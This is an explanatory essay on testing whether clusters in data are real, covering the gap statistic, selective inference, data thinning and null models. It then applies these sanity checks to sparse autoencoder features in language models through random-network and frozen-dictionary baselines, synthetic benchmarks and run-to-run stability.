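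The reference data are usually spread evenly over a box that encloses the real data. The version described in R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters* aligns this box with the data's main directions of variation by default. It also defaults to plain distances, whereas Tibshirani and colleagues proposed squared ones, so two papers may report different quantities as the gap statistic.

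The gap statistic can return a single group. The Calinski-Harabasz index and the silhouette can't, because the Calinski-Harabasz formula divides by zero when there is only one group, and the silhouette is calculated from distances to points in another group. A researcher who calculates either of these two indices for two to ten groups and reports the best result will therefore report at least two clusters, even if the data have none.

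### One bell curve cut in half

Suppose that 200 people take a test and their scores follow a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. K-means with two groups cuts the curve at its mean. People in the upper half score √(2/π), or about 0.8, above the mean on average, and people in the lower half score the same amount below it. The halves therefore differ by 1.6 standard deviations. The variance between them is 0.8 squared, or 2/π, which is 64 per cent of the total, and the other 36 per cent is within them. This gives

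CH = (0.637 / 1) / (0.363 / 198) ≈ 347

although there are no clusters. The average silhouette is about 0.55. That is well above the 0.34 for the Dutch depression patients and the 0.26 for the Chinese sepsis patients, partly because silhouettes tend to be higher with one variable than with many.

Trying more groups makes the index more misleading. With the best possible cuts, the Calinski-Harabasz index for the same bell curve rises from about 419 for three groups to 491 for four and 561 for five, so a researcher who tried two to five groups and chose the highest score would report five.

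The index behaves differently with two variables. A round, bell-shaped cloud of 187 points on a plane, the size of the Dutch sample, gives an index of about 86 when cut in half and about 107 when cut into either three or four equal sectors. Chance therefore decides whether three or four groups give the highest index. Dinga and colleagues found a maximum of 109 at three groups, and Drysdale's team found a maximum at four. The match is only rough, because hierarchical clustering doesn't cut a cloud into exact sectors, but neither result would be surprising if the patients formed a single cloud.

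The gap statistic correctly indicates that a bell curve is one cluster. Cutting the curve in half divides W by only 2.75, which is less of an improvement than the factor of 4 from cutting the evenly spread reference data in half.

### Testing groups on the data that made them

A t-test cannot confirm the two halves, even though it gives t = 18.6 and a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰. (With one variable and two groups, t² equals the Calinski-Harabasz index.) The test assumes that the groups were fixed before anyone looked at the scores. K-means put the high scorers in one group and the low scorers in the other, so a difference between the groups was guaranteed.

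Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, showed this with 2,000 artificial data sets, each with 100 items and no clusters. They used hierarchical clustering to divide each data set into three groups, then compared two of the groups with a standard test. The test produced far too many small p-values.

They also showed that splitting the sample does not help. The researcher clusters half of the items, sorts the other half into the resulting groups, and runs the test only on the second half. The p-values were again far too small. The new items are still grouped by their position, with those on the left going into the left-hand group, so the groups will differ on these items too. The same reasoning applies to the sepsis patients whom Seymour and colleagues assigned to the nearest phenotype.

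Selective inference corrects the p-value by allowing for the way the groups were chosen. Gao, Bien and Witten ask how large the difference would tend to be among data sets in which the algorithm finds these same two groups:

p = P(D ≥ d, given that D is in S)

Here d is the observed distance between the two group centres, and D is the distance that would arise by chance if the true centres coincided. S is the set of distances at which the algorithm would still return the same two groups. To find S, the method moves the groups closer together and further apart along the line between their centres and calculates when the clustering would change. In one of the paper's examples, the centres were 4 units apart and the same groups came back at any distance of 2.8 or more. The test therefore compares 4 only with chance distances of at least 2.8, so 4 looks much less unusual than it would among all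 chance distances.

Chen and Witten (2022) extended the approach to k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*. The original test requires researchers to know the noise variance, and *Selective inference for clustering with unknown variance* (2023) addresses the case where they don't.

These tests check whether two groups have different averages, which is a narrower question than whether clusters exist. In Gao, Bien and Witten's model, each item's measurement is its own true value plus noise, and the null hypothesis is that the true values in the two groups have the same average. If patients differ continuously in severity and the measurements are fairly accurate, the severe half has a higher true average than the mild half, so the test should reject the null hypothesis even though there is no gap between the halves.

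### Splitting each measurement in two

Data thinning avoids using the same data twice by splitting every measurement instead of splitting the sample. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, showed how to do this for many kinds of data. For a measurement x with normally distributed noise of variance σ², the researcher draws

x₁ from a normal distribution with mean εx and variance ε(1 − ε)σ²

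and sets x₂ = x − x₁. The number ε, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the information goes into the first part. If x is 10, σ² is 4 and ε is one half, x₁ comes from a bell curve with mean 5 and variance 1. It might be 5.7, which leaves 4.3 for x₂.

The two parts are statistically independent. The researcher can cluster the items on x₁ and test for differences between the clusters on x₂. Every item has both parts, so the researcher doesn't need to sort new items into the clusters. For the bell curve of test scores, the halves formed from x₁ would have no expected difference on x₂, which is correct.

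This depends on knowing σ². If the researcher uses a wrong value σ̃², the covariance between the parts is ε(1 − ε)(σ² − σ̃²) instead of zero, and some of the chance pattern in x₁ carries over into x₂. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, argue that needing to know σ² makes the method circular for clustering. If the data contain real clusters, the right variance is the variance inside each cluster, but the researcher can't calculate that without knowing the clusters. The researcher can calculate the variance of the whole sample, but it's too large because it includes the distances between clusters.

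The error can be large. Suppose the data have two equally large clusters, each with variance 1, whose centres are 3 units apart. The whole-sample variance is then 3.25. Thinning with that value and ε = 0.5 produces two parts with a correlation of about −0.53 inside each cluster. Hivert and colleagues simulated a case in which an algorithm wrongly splits a real cluster in two. When they used the whole-sample variance, the test on the second part found a significant difference between the two pieces too often.

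They also found that the method loses power when the algorithm recovers the true clusters. Thinning with the whole-sample variance makes the two parts uncorrelated across the sample, so the second part retains little of the difference that the clustering found in the first. Thinning is more reliable when the noise level is known from other data, such as repeated measurements of the same items.

### Simulating data without clusters

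A more direct way to judge an index is to find out what values it takes on data without clusters. The procedure works with any index and any clustering method:

1. Fit a distribution without clusters to the data, such as a single Gaussian with the same means and correlations.
2. Draw an artificial data set with the same number of items.
3. Run the whole procedure on it, including any selection or rescaling of variables and the search over different numbers of groups. Record the best index value.
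4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say B = 1,000.
5. Calculate p = (1 + m) / (B + 1), where m is the number of artificial data sets whose best value was at least as high as the real one.

The researcher records the best value from each artificial dataset because the value reported from the real data is also the best one. Comparing that value with artificial values for one fixed number of groups would make it look more unusual than it is. Dinga and colleagues used nearly this procedure, but started from the two brain scores instead of the raw connections.

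The same approach is needed for consensus clustering, the method behind the SENECA sepsis phenotypes. High consensus values mean that the groups persist when a fifth of the data is removed, which doesn't establish that they are real. According to *M3C* (John, Watson and colleagues, 2020), Șenbabaoğlu and colleagues showed in 2014 that the method finds groups this persistent in data that have no real groups.

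In one of those experiments, about 300 artificial samples filled a circle evenly. K-means ran 250 times, each time on a random 80 per cent of the samples. The consensus was high for two, three and four groups, and higher still for seven or eight. Samples that filled a square gave particularly stable results with four groups, probably because the four corners fixed the groups' positions.

To imitate real data more closely, the team then generated 50 data sets with the same correlations between genes as in glioblastoma, a brain cancer with four reported subtypes, but with no clusters. A typical one produced consensus plots with four blocks as crisp as those from the real tumours, so a crisp consensus plot is no evidence for the subtypes. The subtypes could still be real, and the silhouette showed more structure in the real data than in the artificial sets.

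John and colleagues turned the idea into a formal test. Their score is the proportion of pairs that are neither nearly always grouped together nor nearly always kept apart, so lower is better. On data without clusters, the score kept falling as the number of groups rose, so it was best at ten groups, the most they tried. They corrected for this by simulating data from a single Gaussian with the real data's correlations and comparing the real and simulated scores at each number of groups. Then they re-examined seven published sets of subtypes.

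| Disease | Subtypes reported | Number favoured by the test | Lowest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma | 4 | 4 | 0.00059 |
| Ovarian cancer | 4 | 5 | 0.0078 |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 2 | 0.0018 |
| Breast cancer | 7 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Diffuse glioma | 4 | 8 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Lupus | 7 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Pheochromocytoma | 4 | 6 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The breast cancer and lupus data showed no significant evidence of clusters, though each had yielded seven published subtypes. The test could have missed real but faint groups. Of the five data sets that did show significant evidence of clusters, only glioblastoma kept its original number of groups, although four groups were also significant for lung cancer. The ovarian result is weaker than it looks, because its p-value is the lowest from tests of several numbers of groups. If nine numbers were tried, the simplest correction multiplies the p-value by nine,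 which gives 0.07.

### How the null model can mislead

A low p-value from this procedure means only that the null model would rarely produce such a high index. How strongly this supports the existence of clusters depends on the null model. The next table shows the Calinski-Harabasz index for 200 points on a line, drawn from each of four distributions and split into two groups at their mean.

| Distribution | Clusters? | Variance between halves | Index |
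|---|---|---|---|
| Double exponential (sharp peak, long tails) | No | 50% | 198 |
| Bell curve | No | 64% | 347 |
| Two bell curves, centres 3 standard deviations apart | Yes | 75% | 586 |
| Evenly spread | No | 75% | 594 |

If the researcher uses a bell curve as the null, the evenly spread data will look strongly clustered. If the null is an even spread, as it usually is for the gap statistic, the two genuine clusters will go undetected. Avoiding both errors requires some knowledge of what the data would look like without clusters.

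Correlations matter even more, so a null model has to reproduce them. For example, 200 points might form a single bell-shaped cloud in two variables with a correlation of 0.8. Cutting the cloud in two across its long axis gives an index of about 266. A null model with the same variances but no correlation gives about 92, so the test would give overwhelming evidence for clusters in a cloud that has none. Data on symptoms, blood tests and gene activity are full of such correlations.

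A null model that matches all the correlations in the data makes faint clusters harder to detect. Real clusters create correlations of their own, because items in one group tend to be high on several variables together, and the null model reproduces these too. The strict test is still worth using, because a larger sample can reveal a cluster that it missed.

Unequal clusters can also go undetected. Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, placed two round clusters five standard deviations apart on a plane and varied their sizes. The gap statistic detected both when the larger had up to four times as many points as the smaller, but only one when the larger had 1,360 points and the smaller had 170. In other data it errs toward too many clusters. John and colleagues found that in gene data it kept rising with the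 number of groups, whatever the structure.

In long-tailed data, a few extreme items far from the rest can also form a small "cluster" with a high silhouette, which a Gaussian null would hardly ever reproduce. This is a particular problem for texts described by their active dictionary features, as in Nick and Lily's work, because most entries are zero and a few are large. A null made by shuffling each feature's values among the texts keeps the zeros and extremes but destroys the correlations between features. One compromise is to draw correlated Gaussian numbers and replace each with that feature's real value of the same rank, which keeps each feature's distribution and roughly preserves the correlations.

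### Clusters of dictionary features

Researchers can cluster dictionary features to see whether they form families. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, an informal post by Team Steer, did this for features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The team compared the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The clustering method, HDBSCAN, finds regions where points are packed more densely than in their surroundings and labels the remaining points as noise. Unlike k-means, it doesn't need the number of groups in advance or force every point into a group.

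Some of the clusters are easy to interpret. One contains 17 features for compass directions, and another contains features for days of the week and one for "yesterday". But HDBSCAN labelled more than 90 per cent of the features as noise in every layer of Gemma, and about 65 per cent even in the best layer of GPT-2 Small. Team Steer acknowledge that this is a reason for suspicion. The post reports neither a validity index nor a null model, so it doesn't show how many clusters the same settings would find in a dictionary without families.

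Comparing the features with random directions would be too easy a test. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, and among 24,000 random directions, even the closest pair would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2. Almost any two related features would be more similar than that. A more demanding test would generate artificial directions with the same average and correlations as the real ones, run HDBSCAN on them with the same settings, and compare the two results by number of clusters and share of directions labeled as noise.

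The post's cluster maps can't replace such a test, because they show only the features that HDBSCAN assigned to a cluster. Some of the empty space between groups may have contained the features it discarded.

The labels are better evidence, because HDBSCAN used only the features' directions and not the texts on which they are active. Features with similar directions seem to have related meanings. But that would also be true if meaning changed gradually from one direction to the next, and any small neighbourhood would then look like a family. Researchers could check by grouping some of the "noise" features with their nearest neighbours and asking people to rate the coherence of these groups and the HDBSCAN clusters without knowing which are which.

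Labels for whole clusters need a control as well. A language model gave one cluster of 11 features a joint label about cooking. Several of the features' individual labels were about recipes, but two were about punctuation, one about numerical values and one about spatial relationships. Team Steer take this as a sign that the cluster reveals a meaning the separate labels missed. They may be right, but a language model asked for a common theme may also find one in an arbitrary set of features. Giving it random sets of 11 features would show how often that happens.

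Even a cluster that passed all these tests might come from the autoencoder rather than from GPT-2. The compass cluster includes five features for "west" and four for "north", and Team Steer suggest the SAE may have spread one concept over several dictionary entries. Tests with artificial directions can't show whether GPT-2 groups these words or the SAE's training produced the duplicates. Finding out requires a null model for the whole dictionary, with an SAE trained on a network that never learned the concepts.

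## Do sparse autoencoders find features where none were learned?

Team Steer could not tell whether the five features for "west" came from GPT-2 or from the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The same doubt applies to whole dictionaries, since an SAE might produce easily labelled features even from a network that has learned nothing. To check this, researchers have randomised parts of the system and repeated the analysis, and some of the usual measures of quality barely changed.

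### What to randomise

A null model for clusters is a data set without groups. A dictionary of features depends on the network, the activations it produces and the SAE trained on them, so researchers can build a null model by removing the structure from any of the three.

One test is to train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a network with random weights. This network processes the same text as a trained network but has learned nothing from it. If its features score as well as the trained network's, a good score is not evidence that features reflect anything a network learned, so it can't support a claim about the network's mechanism.

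Another option is to keep the trained network and freeze part of the SAE at random values. If the frozen SAE scores as well as an ordinary one, a good score is not evidence that an SAE has found the model's own directions.

Researchers can also replace the activations with noise that has the same averages and correlations. Such noise is not a sum of a few items from a fixed list, so this null tests the claim that activations are made of discrete features. It is the closest equivalent of the Gaussian data that Dinga and colleagues used to test depression subtypes. The studies below run similar tests, but none trains an SAE on noise with the covariance of a language model's activations.

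A null that scores well undermines the evidence for a claim, but the claim may still be true.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, which tests each of thousands of small volumes of the brain separately, found places where activity seemed to follow the task. With 50,000 volumes and a threshold of P < 0.001, about 50 would pass by chance. The apparent activity disappeared once the analysis corrected for the number of tests.

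Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a similar problem that is harder to correct. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations, on BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes at every layer predicted whether a film review was positive or negative much better than chance. The team then gave BERT random weights 100 times and trained new probes each time. At no layer did probes on the trained model do significantly better than probes on the random versions. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, those on the trained model did significantly better only at the middle layers.

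Probes can predict sentiment from a random network because it still passes on information about the words in a review, and words like "awful" indicate sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Correcting for multiple tests wouldn't rule out the probes on BERT, because they really do predict sentiment. Comparing them with probes on a random network shows how much the trained layers add to what is already in the text.

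In a third experiment, the trained model's final layers did clearly outperform random ones. Probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small open model. Its embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variance in location. This fell to about 38 per cent after the embeddings passed through random layers.

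Méloux and colleagues add that an explanation can beat every null without being the only one that fits. Suppose parts A and B of a network both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. An explanation based only on A predicts the output perfectly, and so does one based only on B. To find out that both matter, a researcher has to intervene, for example by setting A to 1 when the input is 0, then doing the same with B.

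### Labels for an untrained network

An automatic interpretability score measures how well a written label predicts when a feature is active. Once a language model has written the label, it or another model uses the label to make predictions about further passages, in one of three ways:

- In simulation, it predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values.
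- In detection, it decides which passages activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.

Detection and fuzzing often use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three untrained versions. One had its original weights from before training. Another had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third was similar but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also replaced the trained model's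 embeddings with fresh noise every time a token appeared. They scored 100 features from each SAE.

In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The control had trained weights but lacked the consistent input that the untrained versions had. Most of the score therefore seems to depend on each token having a consistent vector, and little on what the network has learned.

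This may be because some features in the untrained versions respond mainly to a single token. In one version, a feature was active on "small", and its label mentioned adjectives describing size. The dictionary for the largest model has about 262,000 entries, and the model's vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, so every token could have its own entry. Such features are easy to label, although the labelling model doesn't always find the obvious label. Another feature was most active on "Stark", in passages about Tony Stark and the town of Starkville, but its label described people or entities with authority over something.

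Reconstruction did not separate the versions well either. The usual measure is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is the real activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and x̄ is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always returning the average. The values were broadly similar for the trained and untrained versions, and often far lower for the noise control.

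Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t, counted over its most strongly activating passages. This quantity, called entropy, is zero for a feature that responds to a single token. In the trained model it rose from layer to layer, but in the untrained versions it stayed low. Some features of the trained model also combined high entropy with an accurate label. In the untrained versions, features that were active on many different tokens tended to have poor labels.

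The noise control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of meaning. Features that respond to many tokens and still have accurate labels seem to require training.

### Structure that a random network passes on

It may be wrong to call the features of a random network false discoveries. Heap and colleagues suggest that the input text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where z is a list of a few active items and D contains a direction for each item. After multiplication by any matrix W, it becomes

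Wx = (WD)z

The same few items are active, and only their directions have changed. An SAE that recovers those directions has found something real that the network didn't learn.

Random layers may also create apparent sparsity. Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions and compared it with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. SAEs could describe the structured data with fewer active entries than the noise, but the difference was much smaller after both passed through a random two-layer network. An SAE that rebuilds activations well from a few entries is therefore weak evidence that the network represents discrete features.

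Some earlier comparisons had clearly favoured trained networks. Heap and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues in which automatic scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models. In Heap and colleagues' own tests, the gap between trained and random models was also larger for the smallest models than for the largest. Karvonen and colleagues found that, in models trained on chess games, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A possible reason is that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, don't correspond to single tokens. In text, a rare word often corresponds to a specific concept, so a feature for that one word already looks meaningful.

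### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and froze parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the directions. They tested three baselines:

- A frozen decoder has random directions that never change, while the encoder learns as usual.
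- A soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but each can move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stays at 0.8 or higher.
- A frozen encoder computes each feature's activity from a random projection of the activations. Only the directions and the activation thresholds are learned.

The table below gives results for a layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 160 features active per token. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature predicts a property such as the topic of a news story, where 0.5 is chance. Editing measures whether changing features can switch the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping French as its answer for the language spoken there.

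| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, while the trained SAEs scored 0.72 on both. But those two baseline scores come from different baselines, the first with a frozen decoder and the second with a soft-frozen one, and no single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every measure.

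The team also tested whether fully trained SAEs scored higher than the baselines across two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B. The difference was significant in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per SAE, these tests could easily miss a real difference, so the non-significant results don't show that the baselines were as good as the fully trained SAEs.

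An edit that does nothing should get an editing score of about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone. On Llama, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and probed at chance level, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, close to the fully trained SAE's 0.527. Near-equal editing scores on Llama are therefore uninformative. In the table, the fully trained SAE is 0.22 above 0.5 and the frozen decoder is only 0.05 above it, a much larger relative difference than the one between their raw scores.

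The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, but its features are less random than the name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a soft-frozen feature can align with a learned direction far more closely than chance would predict. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that it has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given true feature, but it may not need to be that close to be useful. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.681. This is harder to explain by partial learning, although a feature could still reach a similarity of 0.31 to a learned direction.

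Automatic interpretability scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder could learn in two of the baselines. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model label each feature from up to 15 passages, then tested the label on 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 random ones that didn't. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7. The score therefore falls when the activation rule is random, but it barely changes when the directions are constrained.

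In a partial test of covariance, drawing the frozen decoder's random directions from a Gaussian with the covariance of the real activations raised explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570. This suggests that some of an SAE's reconstruction score comes from ordinary correlations between dimensions. The rest of the gap to 0.852 depends on learning the directions, but a dictionary can learn to reconstruct well without finding the right features.

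### Data with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers generate artificial activations from features they choose. Korznikov and colleagues made 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them, with varying strengths, for each data point. They gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and number of active features.

When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these three matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, which uses the top-k rule of Gao and colleagues, found 99.9 per cent of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The top-k design recovered 43 per cent of the features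 and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them the most common ones.

This test may be harder than the real problem, because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions crowd each other. A typical feature's similarity to its closest neighbour is about 0.35. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) describe a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where this similarity is about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would be about as crowded. Some of the benchmark's features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

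Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 entries, fewer than the number of true features, because they expect real models to have more features than an SAE has entries. They measured how well each entry detected its closest true feature with the F1 score, which combines the share of the entry's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches. The best SAEs scored about 0.88. Probes trained with the right answers scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features.

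Matryoshka SAEs found the features best, but their reconstruction was poor. In these SAEs, the first part of the dictionary must also be able to rebuild the input on its own. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active entries one at a time, had the best reconstruction but detected features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the input better and detected features worse. They were using accidental overlaps between features to rebuild the input.

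Reconstruction is sometimes a better guide. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark with 20 active entries, explained variance ranked them in the same order as similarity to the true features. The top-k design came first, with an explained variance of 0.897 and a similarity of 0.644, and Matryoshka came last, with 0.773 and 0.309. The two teams got different results for Matryoshka SAEs, perhaps because they used different settings. A reconstruction score can help compare similar SAEs, but it doesn't measure what share of the features any of them has found.

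### Would better dictionaries pass?

Some researchers blame the training method or the data. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports an algorithm, GBA, that recovered nearly all of 4,096 artificial features in 128 dimensions. But each data point combined only three features, compared with 20 in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. This fits *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which argues from theory and simulations that SAEs generally can't recover all the features unless very few are active at once. It is unknown whether a language model's activations are that sparse.

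Another proposal is to train SAEs on a narrower range of text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that an SAE trained on general text uses up its limited dictionary on common patterns. They trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using activations from two Gemma 2 models. On medical text, their SAEs explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs trained on general text. The features were also more specific. One responded to infectious mononucleosis and another to fractures of the femur, whereas the Gemma Scope features they list include "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

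Medical training plausibly gives more useful medical features, but the comparison doesn't show that the model itself learned those features. An SAE trained on medical text should reconstruct medical activations better than one trained on everything, whatever its dictionary entries represent. Training and the team's interpretability tests each used 49 million tokens from the same data set of about 50 million, so nearly all the test text had been in the training data.

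The automatic scores also don't capture the difference O'Neill and colleagues care about. The ten medical features they list and the nine from Gemma Scope both have an average F1 score of 0.95. A label such as "the term 'often'" predicts a feature's activity very well even though the feature is trivial. The paper has no baseline with a random network or a frozen SAE. Training a frozen-encoder SAE on the same medical text would show how much of the improvement comes from the narrower text alone.

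### Which metrics have passed

| Metric | Trained or random network | Learned or frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Broadly similar | Learned SAE higher in all 30 comparisons |
| Automatic interpretability score | Similar in large models, some difference in small ones | Similar with a soft-frozen decoder, much higher than with a frozen encoder |
| Probing with one feature | Not tested with SAEs | Learned SAE significantly higher in 21 of 30 |
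| Editing | Not tested | Learned SAE significantly higher in 20 of 30 |
| Spread of activity over tokens | Higher in the later layers of trained networks | Not tested |

Explained variance passes the frozen-dictionary test most clearly, but it can be high even when a sparse autoencoder finds fewer than a tenth of the true features. Automatic interpretability scores fail the random-network test in the models where people most want to use them, so an average score of 0.9 is not evidence that a large model learned the concepts in the labels. Probing and editing have only partly passed the tests.

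The spread over tokens is the most promising measure for identifying what training adds, if researchers read it together with the label's accuracy, but so far they have tried it in only one family of models. They have not tested any of these metrics on SAEs trained on noise with the same covariance as real activations, so none yet supports the claim that a model's activations are built from a fixed list of discrete features.

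## What does it show if a cluster or feature reappears in a second run?

Researchers can use a null model, which takes the structure out of the data, to check what the method finds anyway. They can also keep the real data, change something that should not matter, and see whether the same clusters or features come back. A cluster or feature can come back because the method makes the same mistake every time. A real one can also fail to come back, because a network can have several equally good descriptions and each run may find a different one.

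### What researchers can change

| Change | In clustering | In training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | New starting guesses for k-means | New starting weights |
| Sample | A random 80 per cent of the patients | Fresh text from the same source |
| Settings or method | Five groups instead of four, or another algorithm | A larger dictionary, or another type of SAE |
| Data set | Patients in another country | A different kind of text |
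| System studied | No close equivalent | The same kind of language model, trained again from scratch |

Most studies of SAE stability change only the random seed. Paulo and Belrose, for example, trained all their SAEs on the same text in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Differences in the data therefore can't explain why a feature disappears in their study. A feature that reappears might still disappear with other text, just as the sepsis phenotypes reappeared at the original hospitals but not in Europe. Stricter tests are harder to interpret when features don't reappear. Two language models trained separately may have learned different things, in which case their dictionaries should differ.

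Each repetition has to include every step that used the data. The depression biotypes looked stable when the original team repeated only the clustering on resampled data, but in the Dutch data the groups changed when Dinga and colleagues left out one patient and repeated every step.

Similarly, a researcher who finds features linked to deception in one dictionary would need to train a new dictionary and search it, not just repeat the search on new texts.

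### Stable clusters in the wrong number

Some analysts use stability to choose the number of clusters, on the theory that only the right number will give the same groups in every sample. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) showed in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* that this doesn't work for k-means and similar methods. They considered very large samples and an algorithm that always finds the lowest possible sum of squared distances. If only one grouping has the lowest sum, the algorithm finds that grouping in every sample. If several groupings tie, usually because the data are symmetrical, the result depends on chance differences between samples, so the groups change. The number of clusters can be wrong in either case.

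For example, suppose 300 items form three tight groups of 100 on a line, at positions 0, 1 and 3. With k set to two, k-means has to merge two neighbouring groups. Merging the groups at 0 and 1 adds 200 × 0.5² = 50 to the sum of squares, and merging those at 1 and 3 adds 200 × 1² = 200. K-means will therefore merge the groups at 0 and 1 in every sample, and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between runs will be 1, even though the data contain three groups.

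If the last group moves from 3 to 2, both mergers add 50, and which one a run makes is random. Two runs that make different mergers have an ARI of only about 0.10. Only the spacing has changed, and two is still the wrong number of clusters.

Data without clusters can also give stable results. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best way to make two groups is to cut at 0.5, and the best way to make three is to cut at one third and two thirds. Each number of groups has only one best solution, so a large enough sample will give stable groups for any number. The same principle explains the results from the artificial clouds of Pinto and colleagues. A round cloud can be halved equally well in any direction, so its halves vary, whereas an elongated cloud has one best cut.

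Instability between runs is more informative than stability, because it means that at least two groupings fit the data about equally well or that the sample is too small to tell them apart.

### Matching the features of two dictionaries

The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 6,024 in another. Researchers look for counterparts by computing the cosine similarity between the features' directions. The easiest method is to pair each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, but two features may then share a counterpart. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose the similarities are as follows.

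| | Feature X in dictionary 2 | Feature Y in dictionary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A in dictionary 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Feature B in dictionary 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

A and B are both most similar to X. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with Y and B with X because this gives a total similarity of 1.65, compared with 1.00 for pairing A with X and B with Y.

EleutherAI, the research group to which Paulo and Belrose belong, reported in a blog post that matching two dictionaries of 131,000 features this precisely took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Paulo and Belrose compared the two methods and found that the simpler one usually gives nearly the same answer.

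A similarity score also needs a chance level. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine similarity of zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The highest of m draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average. A feature's best match among m random directions therefore has a similarity of about

√(2 ln(m) / d)

The formula gives 0.31 for 512 features in 128 dimensions, and 0.08 for 131,072 features in 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 3 8B's activations. It gives slightly high values for small dictionaries, and the true average with 512 features is nearer 0.27. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore close to chance in a small network but far above chance in a large one.

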